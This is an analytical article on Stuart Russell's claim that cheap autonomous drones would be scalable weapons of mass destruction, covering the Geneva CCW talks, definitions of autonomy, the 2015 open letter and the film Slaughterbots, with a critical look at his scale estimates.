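# Stuart Russell's Argument That Small Autonomous Drones Are Scalable Weapons of Mass Destruction

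## Background: the weapons, the Geneva talks and Russell's part in them

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2015 that small, cheap drones able to find and kill people on their own would be weapons of mass destruction, a category that so far includes nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. Such drones need no pilots, so a few people could launch any number of them. Russell made this argument to diplomats at United Nations weapons talks in Geneva and to the public in a 2017 short film, *Slaughterbots*. Some military analysts reject the argument, and many of the governments and campaigners who, like Russell, want a treaty argue for it on other grounds, mainly the law of war and the morality of letting a machine decide to kill.

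### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It can be an aircraft, a boat, a ground vehicle or a fixed gun. The mass-destruction argument concerns only light flying weapons, each meant to kill a single person.

At the Geneva talks, some delegations treated autonomy as a mysterious property that required learning or even self-awareness. Russell disagrees, and explains autonomy by comparison with a chess program in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. People write the program and a person starts it, but no human chooses the moves after that. The game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before, and the program calculates from the board which pieces to move and which to take. An autonomous weapon works the same way, using what its camera picks up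 after launch. Whoever launched it did not have that information at the time, and so cannot have approved the particular person or vehicle it attacks.

Russell (2019), in *Remarks on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems to the Tweede Kamer*, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, defined an autonomous weapon as one whose specific target no human has identified and approved, either beforehand or at the moment of detection. He gave two reasons for this definition. First, without a human decision on each attack, nobody who knows the situation judges whether the attack is appropriate. Second, the number of attacks can then grow independently of the number of people launching the weapons, which is the premise of the mass-destruction argument.

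A remotely piloted drone does not count as an autonomous weapon. It may hold its course without help, but a person watches the video and decides when to fire, so every attack takes up somebody's attention. Automatic missile defences are harder to classify. A ship's radar-guided gun has to fire faster than a crew could react, so it selects and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, under criteria the crew has set. Russell excludes such systems because they target missiles rather than people, which makes them autonomous but not lethal in his sense. However, guns of this type, such as the American Phalanx, can also engage aircraft and surface vessels, which may have people aboard, and South Korea and Israel have fixed sentry guns that can fire at humans. Still, ship-mounted guns have little to do with Russell's concern, since nobody can send ten thousand of them into a city.

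Russell has called his wording the UN definition, but states had not agreed on one when he did so, and they still have none with legal force. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed the definition among the main points still dividing governments in Geneva.

The UK Ministry of Defence defines autonomy much more strictly than Russell does. In a passage Russell quoted in 2019, the ministry said an autonomous system must "understand higher-level intent and direction", and that such systems do not exist and probably will not for many years, if ever. In its 2022 air-power doctrine, the ministry still distinguished an automated system, which can carry out complicated tasks, from an autonomous one, which can decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. France has likewise reserved the term "autonomous" for systems that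 can change their own rules of operation.

The choice of definition affects which weapons a ban would cover. A drone that searches a street and attacks anyone who matches a stored description is an autonomous weapon by Russell's definition. Under the narrow British definition it is merely automated, because it does not understand anyone's intent, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. A government using that definition could therefore support a ban without giving up anything it might plausibly build. The drawback of the broad definition is that it includes weapons that armed forces have used for decades, and on some versions even land mines. A government's definition also does not predict its position on a treaty. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons in almost the same words as Russell, yet the United States is one of the main opponents of new binding rules.

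### The Geneva talks and the law that already applies

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons liable to cause excessive injury or to strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers a particular kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. By September 2026, 70 of the parties, a majority, supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). At the parties' conference that November, however, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*),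 and the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status they left open.

Most of the detailed work has been done by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party to the convention despite its name. The parties first discussed autonomous weapons at informal meetings in 2014, created the group in 2016 and have sent delegations to it since 2017. In 2023 they asked it to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an international instrument, without deciding in advance whether that instrument would be binding. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reported that the task had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Delegations worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair put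 forward in 2024 and revised as their positions changed. The group can only make recommendations to the parties, who make the decisions.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 contains the closest thing yet to a common definition. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript, In den Bosch called this a "working characterization" and said it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He added that a weapon still fits the description if humans set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack. The small drone in Russell's argument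 would easily qualify. Read literally, the description might also cover a ship's gun that can shoot down a crewed aircraft, although Russell's exclusion of missile defences would leave such a gun out.

The agreement is weaker than its wording suggests. Türkiye told the same session that it would join the consensus on the understanding that paragraph 25 was descriptive and that the agreed elements created no new legal obligations. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points to a problem with the phrase about components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that merely supports a weapon, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. Under the looser phrase, Sari argues, a sensor in a military network might count as part of an autonomous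 weapon simply because its data could be used in an attack. This is a difficulty for large networked forces, but it hardly affects a self-contained drone, which carries its own camera, processor and explosive.

International humanitarian law already governs these weapons, as it governs all others. Under the principle of distinction, forces may not attack civilians or use weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, and the rule of necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Where no treaty applies, the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The group concluded in 2023 that states must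 not deploy an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international law, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. ThePrint reported during the group's 2026 sessions that hardly any binding standards exist specifically for these weapons. Russell thought in 2019 that software could probably tell combatants from civilians in most situations but could not judge proportionality or necessity, so a human would have to judge both before launch for every attack the weapon might make. His case did not rest on this, and he told the Dutch parliamentarians that even weapons that obeyed the law would threaten the security of states and their peoples if countries raced to build them.

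### Russell, the Center and the Future of Life Institute

Russell, born in Portsmouth in 1962, is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,500 universities have used. He is also the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He also has experience in arms control, having worked for more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which involves finding ways to detect secret nuclear tests.

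Russell became involved with autonomous weapons in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign to ban "killer robots". He belonged to its Northern California committee, but the request puzzled him because the organisation had spent four decades investigating atrocities committed by humans. Human Rights Watch warned that a robot might mistake children with toy guns for fighters, and would lack the compassion that can hold a soldier back. Russell replied that computer scientists might begin with a professional code of conduct, along the lines of "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans", which he thought any normal person would accept. He writes in Issues in Science and Technology that he soon learned the interests of states matter more in arms control than the merits of an argument.

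He also came to think the toy-gun example was a strategic mistake. When a campaign focuses on accidental killings, its opponents can answer that better software will make fewer errors than people do. American and British delegations have argued in Geneva that automated target identification can reduce the risk to civilians. Russell objects that this answer assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they now use piloted drones. If more parties use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise however accurate each weapon is. He thinks the dispute over accuracy distracted both sides from how the weapons would change warfare and the balance of power between states and armed groups.

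In April 2015 the CCW meeting in Geneva invited Russell to speak as an expert on AI. His task was to clarify the meaning of autonomy, assess whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh the arguments for and against them. He doubted that appeals to morality and honour would move the governments that mattered, so at the meeting he appealed to their self-interest by presenting cheap autonomous weapons as a future means of mass destruction.

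Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, in 2016 to work on AI systems that serve human interests. His co-investigators included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. The group did not exist when he answered the email or first spoke in Geneva. His expert testimony, including a second Geneva address in November 2017 and his remarks to the Dutch parliament, was his own activity rather than the group's, as was the delegation of scientists he led to the White House.

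The Future of Life Institute is a separate nonprofit. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded it in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. It gives grants, lobbies governments and campaigns under its own name for a treaty on autonomous weapons. After the November 2026 conference, Tegmark complained, in a statement that Løvold quotes, that the consensus principle had produced "an empty agreement". Russell has served on the institute's scientific advisory board, so an endorsement of his argument from the institute is not independent support for it.

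Russell and the institute worked together on the two best-known pieces of the campaign, an open letter and the film *Slaughterbots*. Russell and other AI researchers launched the letter, which called for a ban, in July 2015, and the institute published it on its website. Russell came up with the idea for *Slaughterbots* and made it with writers and filmmakers at Space Digital, a film and digital effects company. The institute paid for the film and released sequels in 2021 and 2025.

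## Russell's case: without operators, numbers have no limit

Russell first put the argument to diplomats on 13 April 2015, in a session on technical issues. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two other speakers: the computer scientist Andrea Omicini and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. According to The New Atlantis (2015), whose correspondent was in Geneva with a campaign group, Russell criticised the delegations for discussing only the weapons of the next few years. He wanted them to ask where an arms race would end and whether that outcome was desirable. A month later he made the same point in the journal Nature. Elektor's *Killer Robots* (2015) reprints the passage, in which he predicted that range, speed and payload would limit autonomous weapons more than any weakness in their software, and that people should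 still expect millions of them.

Russell set out the argument most fully in his 2019 remarks to the Dutch parliament and his 2022 essay. A weapon that finds its own targets needs no operator, and without a human it can be small and cheap. The number someone can launch then depends only on how many factories can make and vehicles can carry, and a large enough number amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. The argument is a forecast, so the fact that no such arsenal exists yet does not by itself refute it.

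### No operator for each weapon

In *Robots in war*, a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, Russell calls a system scalable if simply having more of it increases its impact. Rifles are not scalable by this test. A million Kalashnikovs can kill many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something close to a nation-state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them.

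Russell takes the idea from computing. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer and the company can always buy more computers. If software also makes the decision to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want".

The number of people available to operate piloted weapons limits how many can be used at once. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on terrorism and drone swarms, explained why in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). A security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors because nothing happens in them, but nobody can keep track of 50 aircraft moving through a battle while the people below try to hide. Russell added that he had heard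 of large military drones needing up to 15 people each for launch, maintenance, navigation and targeting.

However, the advantage of autonomy appears only in large attacks. Russell told Crowder that anyone using a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who would do the job better for now. In his May 2022 article *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, he wrote that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons would not be very different from the same numbers of piloted ones. He expected either kind to raise the deaths in a typical attack on civilians from tens to hundreds. He made a partial exception for assassinations, because an autonomous weapon has no radio link for defenders to jam or trace.

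Operators also limit how many drones can attack at the same time much more than how many a force can use over a year, since a pilot who has lost one drone can launch another. Autonomy makes it possible to carry out a very large attack all at once without a large organisation whose members might talk or refuse. Similarly, Russell notes that the weapons would suit repression because nobody can bribe them or beg them for mercy.

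### Small and cheap

Tanks, helicopters and infantrymen are so large and expensive partly because of the human involved. Without a human, Russell writes in Issues in Science and Technology, a lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish, and three grams of explosive (he had suggested one gram in 2015) would be enough to kill a person at close range.

Russell's price estimates are rough comparisons. In a 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, a company that runs an AI research podcast, he mentioned inch-wide toy quadcopters he had bought for his children at about $2.50 each, and landmines that sell for about $6. He thought autonomous weapons might cost about as much as the mines within a few years. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, assumed $100 each in a 2020 essay, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous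 weapons*. Aguirre's figure is more than 16 times Russell's, and neither man gave a costed design.

Low standards of reliability would also keep the price down. A self-driving car must almost never make a mistake, but Russell considers a weapon that works 80% of the time adequate, and in other interviews he has said that 50% would do. He pointed out to Zeta Alpha that bullets were still considered useful in the Second World War, even though armies fired more than a thousand for every casualty.

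Russell does not extend this reasoning to large weapons. He told Breaking Defense for its 2019 article *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that an American M1A2 tank costs around $9 million and that there are far cheaper ways to destroy a city. Removing the crew would make a tank somewhat smaller and cheaper, but not enough for anyone to buy a million.

Russell's claim that removing the human makes the weapon tiny depends on a prediction about electronics. Remote control already removes the human from the vehicle, so a drone can be small without being autonomous, as the toy quadcopters were. Autonomy adds weight, because the drone has to carry a processor and the power to run it. Russell acknowledged in his May 2022 article that a fully autonomous quadcopter then had to be "relatively large (50cm or so)", but he expected special-purpose chips with the AI built in to reduce this to a few centimetres.

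### What fits in a container

Russell estimated for the Dutch parliamentarians that a single container truck or cargo aircraft could carry roughly a million lethal weapons, which would need perhaps two or three human operators instead of two or three million. In the 2022 essay he called the container scenario "speculative". He has also given a higher figure, about three million weapons in one lorry trailer, in a quotation that kottke.org reposted under the title *Our tiny autonomous killer drone future*.

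A standard 40-foot shipping container holds about 67 cubic metres, so a million weapons would have 67 cubic centimetres each, equal to a cube about four centimetres on a side. This is consistent with Russell's tin of shoe polish if the weapons pack together with no wasted space. Weight is just as tight, since a usual limit of about 27 tonnes allows 27 grams each. Three million weapons in a long American trailer, which holds about 110 cubic metres, would have less than 40 cubic centimetres each.

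The same container would hold far fewer of the drones that Russell said in 2022 were needed for full autonomy. A craft 50 centimetres across and 10 centimetres high takes up 25 litres if it does not fold, so the container would hold 2,680, and a million would fill more than 370 containers. Three people with a lorry could not move that many containers, though a state could. In 2019 Russell cited a prototype by the Swiss defence department as proof that a device of the size shown in *Slaughterbots* could kill. The prototype supports his claim about the explosive, but it does not show that a device so small could find a person by itself.

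Russell's high figure of two or three million operators for a million weapons works out to two or three people per weapon, more than a small piloted drone needs. His low figure includes only the people who give the command. People would also have to charge, load and release the weapons, and unless machines did this too, the workforce would grow with the size of the attack. Russell's comparison is therefore sound only for the moment of attack, when one command could set off any number of weapons.

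### Selective, hard to trace and without a threshold

Russell argues that these weapons would in some ways be worse than existing weapons of mass destruction, partly because an attacker could choose the victims. In the 2022 essay he imagines a swarm programmed to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic or religious group. In 2019 he described the advantage for a conqueror, who could kill only the people likely to resist an occupation.

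Aguirre concedes that a more responsible commander could use the same capability to spare children and the wounded. He still thinks it would make mass killing more likely, because attackers could more easily persuade themselves that the victims deserved to die. In practice, software that guessed people's religion from their clothing or faces would make many mistakes, though a government bent on genocide might not care.

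Drones would also leave buildings standing, so an attacker could take over a working city, whereas a nuclear strike ruins the territory it is meant to win. Russell went further on the Future of Life Institute podcast, saying that a large swarm could control a metropolitan area the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and staying there as a threat to the rest. That would be harder than a single attack because small battery-powered drones cannot stay in the air for long. The attacker would need a steady supply of charged drones and people or machines to maintain them.

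Russell called the weapons "unattributable" in 2019. Kallenborn partly disagrees, because investigators could examine the many drones that would fall to the ground in a large attack. Russell replied that a mortar bomb made in Vietnam does not prove that the Vietnamese fired it. Investigators may well learn from the wreckage who made the drones without learning who launched them. Even so, Russell's claim is more convincing for a single assassination than for an attack with a million drones, since an order that large would probably leave records with a factory, a shipper and a bank.

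The last difference is that drone attacks could escalate gradually. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and any use would cross an obvious line. Russell told the Dutch parliament that drone attacks could grow smoothly from 100 casualties to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. No single step would look much worse than the one before, so there would be no natural place to stop. This follows quite directly from scalability, because the attacker can choose any number of weapons. Artillery and ordinary bombing have no threshold either, and both have killed people on this scale. But a bigger drone attack would take only more drones, without the extra crews and guns that a bigger bombardment needs.

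### Is mass destruction a logical consequence of autonomy?

Russell told the Dutch parliamentarians that a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons, and that this was "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". Breaking the expected number of deaths into its parts makes it possible to test this claim:

**expected deaths = N × w × p × k**

Here N is the number of weapons launched, w is the share that work, p is the share of working weapons that get past any defences, and k is the share of those that find and kill a person. Military planners combine similar quantities. *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors*, from the US National Academies, combines a weapon's reliability, the effectiveness of defences and the probability of damage on arrival into a single chance of destroying a target.

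The number of weapons an attacker can launch, N, is limited by how many it can obtain, transport and release and, if the weapons need operators, by how many those operators can control at once. The lowest of these limits determines N. Autonomy removes only the limit set by operators, so a group with 50 drones and 50 pilots could not launch more drones by making them autonomous.

The definition of autonomy therefore implies that the number of people need not limit the number of weapons, but not that anyone can obtain a million weapons or that enough of them would work, get past defenses and kill. Russell told Crowder that the mass-destruction problem "doesn't apply so much" to submarine warfare or aerial combat, and he told Zeta Alpha that nobody would buy millions of autonomous submarines because they would still be very expensive. If autonomy alone led to mass destruction, it would do so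 for submarines too. He also told Breaking Defense that the remaining barrier was mass production, which is why he wants a treaty to prevent it. Such a treaty could not help if mass destruction were inescapable once weapons became autonomous.

Russell wrote in 2019 that autonomous weapons are "potentially" scalable weapons of mass destruction. On the podcast in 2021, he claimed only that scalability is a logical consequence of autonomy, which is easier to defend.

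How much the other terms matter depends on N. The table uses Russell's figure of 80% for the share of weapons that work, both for a container of tiny drones and for a container of the 50-centimetre drones that full autonomy required in 2022. The remaining shares are illustrative.

| Share that get past defences | Share of those that find and kill a person | Expected deaths, 1,000,000 launched | Expected deaths, 2,680 launched |
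|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 800,000 | about 2,100 |
| 50% | 50% | 200,000 | about 540 |
| 10% | 10% | 8,000 | about 20 |

The table shows the strength of Russell's argument as well as its weakness. With a million weapons, an attack in which 99 out of every 100 working drones failed would still kill more than twice as many people as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Russell relied on this in the quotation on kottke.org, where he imagined ten million weapons and said that only 5 or 10% of them would have to find a target. Aguirre similarly calculated the cost of each death as $400, assuming that half the weapons would succeed and that delivery would double their cost. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon.

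Simple multiplication is misleading, though, if the shares change as the attack grows. Russell suggests that an attacker worried about failures could send three weapons instead of one. If each has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three will fail less than 1% of the time. But failures in a large attack would often have a common cause. A software fault would affect every copy, and so might an effective jammer or a closed door. Kallenborn adds that drones that share information can also share errors, so one drone's mistake can spread to 10,000. If the drones did not coordinate at all, many of them would go after the same person.

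The people under attack would also react. A critic replying to Aguirre's essay pointed out that small, cheap drones have a short range and need time to spread across a city, that most people are indoors or in vehicles at any time, and that warnings would travel quickly by phone. On this view, k would fall within minutes of the first explosions. The critic was reasoning from the consumer drones of 2020 and had no test results. Russell expects the weapons to hunt people inside buildings too. Making the drones smaller would affect several terms. Russell wrote in Nature that smaller drones are more agile and harder to hit but do not fly as far, so an attacker who fitted more of them into a container could reach less of the city.

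Russell treats these quantities as changeable. He told the Dutch parliament that developing defences against swarms should be a high priority, which makes sense only if defences can lower the share of drones that get through. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke likewise consider both the danger of an attack by autonomous swarms and the barriers and disincentives to one.

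### Why Russell argued from security

Russell dislikes the campaign's early emphasis on accidents for the same reason. Better software weakens an objection based on accidents but strengthens one based on scale, because more of the weapons reach their targets.

Russell told Zeta Alpha that it was "sort of an insult" to an AI researcher to claim that robots could not tell civilians from combatants, and that he had bet his field could solve the problem. By this account, he wrote back to Human Rights Watch that he did not agree with its arguments but supported a ban anyway, because the weapons would shrink, multiply and become weapons of mass destruction. According to the 2022 essay, he arrived at this prediction later, while preparing for the 2015 meeting in Geneva.

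The roboticist Ron Arkin argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. In *Robots in war*, Russell replies that armies would use them differently, and compares Arkin's view to assuming that cruise missiles would replace spears and change nothing else. He also finds Arkin's side inconsistent. It holds that the trained soldiers of civilised countries break the laws of war so often that robots would do better, yet it seems to expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those laws.

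This is a good answer to the general claim that autonomous weapons would protect civilians, but it does not answer the narrower claim that a force trying to obey the law would kill fewer civilians with these weapons than without them. Accuracy still matters, too. Kallenborn observes that even a very low error rate produces many wrongful deaths when a force launches 10,000 drones.

In Geneva, Russell appealed to governments' self-interest by drawing on their distrust of one another. A government that thinks its rivals have no conscience has reason to fear a cheap weapon that anyone can buy. White House officials told Russell that the United States would never use such weapons for mass killing. He considers this irrelevant, because mass production would put the weapons on the arms market, and private owners already hold some 75 million Kalashnikovs. Cheap autonomous weapons would shift power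 from states to terrorists and criminal organisations. The United States accepted similar reasoning when it gave up biological weapons in 1969.

Self-interest can also lead a government to the opposite conclusion. If it believes that its enemies will build these weapons whatever a treaty says, it has a reason to build them first. Russell suspects that this reasoning was behind the cool American and British response in 2015, and by 2021 he thought it was spreading. He said on the podcast that the major powers had gone from finding the technology interesting to fearing that they had to build it because their enemies would.

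## The open letters and the film Slaughterbots

After the cool American and British response in Geneva, Russell and other researchers who wanted a treaty decided they needed "more than PowerPoint presentations", as he writes in Issues in Science and Technology. They appealed first to their own profession, then to heads of government, and in 2017 to the general public. The 2015 letter left out the mass-destruction argument, and most of the film deals with other dangers.

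### The open letter of July 2015

The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He told Zeta Alpha that it grew out of his article in Nature. He and Toby Walsh, another AI researcher, announced it on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that Walsh hoped it would "help move the UN talks along".

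The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Every significant military power could mass-produce them because they need no rare or expensive materials. They would then reach the black market and later terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories also feared that AI weapons would turn the public against their whole field, and they compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

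The letter does not use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" or make Russell's argument about scale. Russell usually cites the Kalashnikov as a weapon that is not scalable, but the letter uses it as an example of a cheap weapon that spreads everywhere.

The omission matters because Russell told the Dutch parliament in 2019 that the AI community had a clear message, expressed in this letter and a later one to President Obama, that autonomous weapons are potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction. Thousands of researchers signed the 2015 letter's call for a ban, but the letter did not make that claim, so their signatures are not evidence that they accept it. Commentators soon used the stronger wording, as in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in Scientific American in August 2015.

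Russell has given two different figures for the number of researchers who signed, because people kept adding their names to the letter. About 1,500 had signed when he and Walsh announced it. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later gave a total of 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 researchers. Russell put the number of researchers at over 3,700 in January 2019 and at 4,667, plus nearly 27,000 others, in 2022. By 2026 the institute's website showed 34,378 signatures in all.

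Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk attracted most of the headlines, but the signatories also included 14 current and former presidents of AI and robotics organisations. The Financial Times supported a ban, which pleased Russell because the newspaper is not known for pacifism.

### Letters to Obama and Cameron

On 4 April 2016, 41 leading American AI researchers sent the next letter, to President Obama. According to Russell, they included almost all the living presidents of the AAAI, the main professional society for artificial intelligence. British researchers sent a similar letter to the prime minister, David Cameron.

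The British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, rejected the researchers' request in a reply that Russell later quoted in evidence to a UK Parliament committee. Fallon repeated his ministry's position that fully autonomous systems did not yet exist, and added that "it is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". His reply makes sense only under the ministry's narrow definition of autonomy, so he was answering about a different kind of weapon from the one the researchers had asked about.

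Russell also led a delegation of scientists to the White House, but neither government came round to a ban.

### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell decided to make a film partly because of a meeting with a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official told him "with a straight face" that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the software in the *Terminator* films that becomes conscious and tries to exterminate humanity. Russell had never suggested they would. He told Crowder that if someone in that position had misunderstood the concern so badly, probably everyone else had too.

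Newspapers and broadcasters made the problem worse by illustrating stories about autonomous weapons with pictures of the Terminator, a humanoid robot assassin. Russell thought these pictures misled people by making the weapons look like science fiction and by suggesting that the danger lay in machines that hate people. He worries instead about machines that do exactly what someone has programmed them to do. He wanted the public to picture something more accurate, a small quadcopter.

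Russell wrote a one-page outline and took it to filmmakers at Space Digital, who kept little of it. Matt Wood wrote the script, Stewart Sugg directed and Matt Nelson produced, and the Future of Life Institute funded the film once they had roughly agreed on a script. The opening scene, in which a chief executive presents the weapon on stage, was entirely Space Digital's idea. The team considered 10 or 15 names for the weapon. They wanted to avoid "drones" because American officials disliked hearing that word, which also describes their remotely piloted aircraft, in discussions of a ban. Russell told Crowder that the name they chose, "slaughterbots", probably came from the production team. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one in the executive's hand.

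### What the film shows

*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes and has two storylines. In the first, the head of a fictional arms company called StratoEnergetics demonstrates a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it and attacks a mannequin with a small explosive charge. He tells his audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order would be enough to kill half a city, and only the "bad" half.

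In the second storyline, unknown attackers use the weapons to murder members of the US Congress and then students in several countries. *Spiel mir den Code vom Tod* (Belser and Kipfer, 2021), an article in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat, gives the fictional death toll as 8,300 students at twelve universities. The drones spare others in the same rooms because the attackers targeted only those who had shared a video about political corruption on social media.

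Russell told Crowder that the film was meant to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". However, the destruction of half a city appears only in the sales pitch. The killings shown are selective, and investigators cannot discover who ordered them. These scenes illustrate Russell's claim about a million weapons in a container much less directly than his claims that the weapons would be selective and hard to trace.

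The university attack does involve scale. If each drone kills one person, the attack needs at least 8,300 drones, and piloting that many at once would take thousands of people. The attack on Congress is small enough for human pilots to carry out.

The executive's price is also close to one that Russell's ally Anthony Aguirre estimated three years later. At Aguirre's $400 per death, $25 million would pay for 62,500 deaths, or half the population of a city of 125,000. This agreement is weak support for either figure, since Aguirre helped found the institute that paid for the film and neither figure comes from a costed design. The executive also promises that nothing can stop the weapons. When Crowder asked whether this was just salesmanship, Russell said that of course a salesman would say so, but that he knew of no effective defence.

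Russell appears for about 40 seconds at the end of the film and says it is "more than just speculation", because it shows the result of combining and miniaturising existing technologies. He adds that AI could greatly benefit humanity, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom". He told Crowder that by benefits in defence he meant uses such as intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defence, rather than robot soldiers that behave better than humans.

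### Release and reception

The institute released the film on 12 November 2017, and Russell showed it to delegates in Geneva that month. It had hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube by early December and millions soon after. An article on CNN called it perhaps the most nightmarish film of the year. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the executive's presentation was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissed the weapons as science fiction. Paul Scharre, who had spoken alongside Russell there in 2015, criticised the film as propaganda.

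Russell says that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace Terminators in news illustrations, the one lasting effect he mentions. He gives no count, and a change in editors' choice of pictures does not show that readers changed their minds. The replacement was also incomplete. On the front page of its campaign website, *Slaughterbots are here*, the Future of Life Institute still complains that the terms "killer robots" and "slaughterbots" make people think of *The Terminator*.

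### The Swiss test

In April 2018 the Swiss defence department's drone and robotics centre tested part of the film's scenario by setting off an equally small explosive charge on a model of a human head. It concluded that a person with such injuries would have very little chance of surviving.

This was apparently the "actual prototype" that Russell cited to the Dutch parliament nine months later. The centre's head, Höpflinger (2022), reports in *Stand und Entwicklung militärischer Roboter* that tests by the centre and other parts of the Swiss procurement agency showed that such a small charge can be lethal, but he does not mention a working drone. Belser and Kipfer, who interviewed him in 2021, write that the centre neither develops nor tests armed drones of its own. "Prototype" therefore seems to overstate what the Swiss built, unless Russell meant only the charge.

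The test did not show whether a drone of that size could carry the charge through a city and reach a particular person, or whether thousands could do so together. Höpflinger writes that most of the technologies already existed in 2022, but that combining them as in the film was still "reine Fiktion" (pure fiction). He adds that nobody had yet coordinated drone swarms outside laboratory conditions, and that robots still had great difficulty in cities and inside buildings, where most of the film's killings take place.

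Höpflinger still calls the film's scenario a possible future threat, and he repeats the argument that one operator commanding hundreds or thousands of robots might achieve effects similar to those of today's weapons of mass destruction.

### The sequel and the campaign since

The institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before an important treaty conference in Geneva. Jones (2021), who announced the film for the institute in *Special Newsletter*, wrote that the weapons in it have become the tool of choice for any group that wants "scalable violence" against a person or a population. Russell took part in an accompanying interview. He also joined a panel discussion, according to *Future of Life Institute* (2021) from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley.

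Unlike the first film, the sequel includes a detailed proposal. It recommends the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. That would ban the small drones in Russell's argument because they target people, regardless of how many an attacker could launch.

Jones acknowledged that critics had called the first film unrealistic, and answered that armies had since used slaughterbots on the battlefield. This answer depends on defining "slaughterbots" broadly. The best-known case, in Libya in 2020, involved the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone the size of a dinner plate that carries enough explosive to destroy a vehicle. If it did attack people autonomously, that is good evidence that autonomous weapons exist, but little evidence about swarms of palm-sized drones.

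The institute now uses "slaughterbots" on its front page to mean autonomous weapons in general. The headline "Slaughterbots are here" is true in that sense, but anyone who has seen the film could easily take it to mean that the film's weapons exist.

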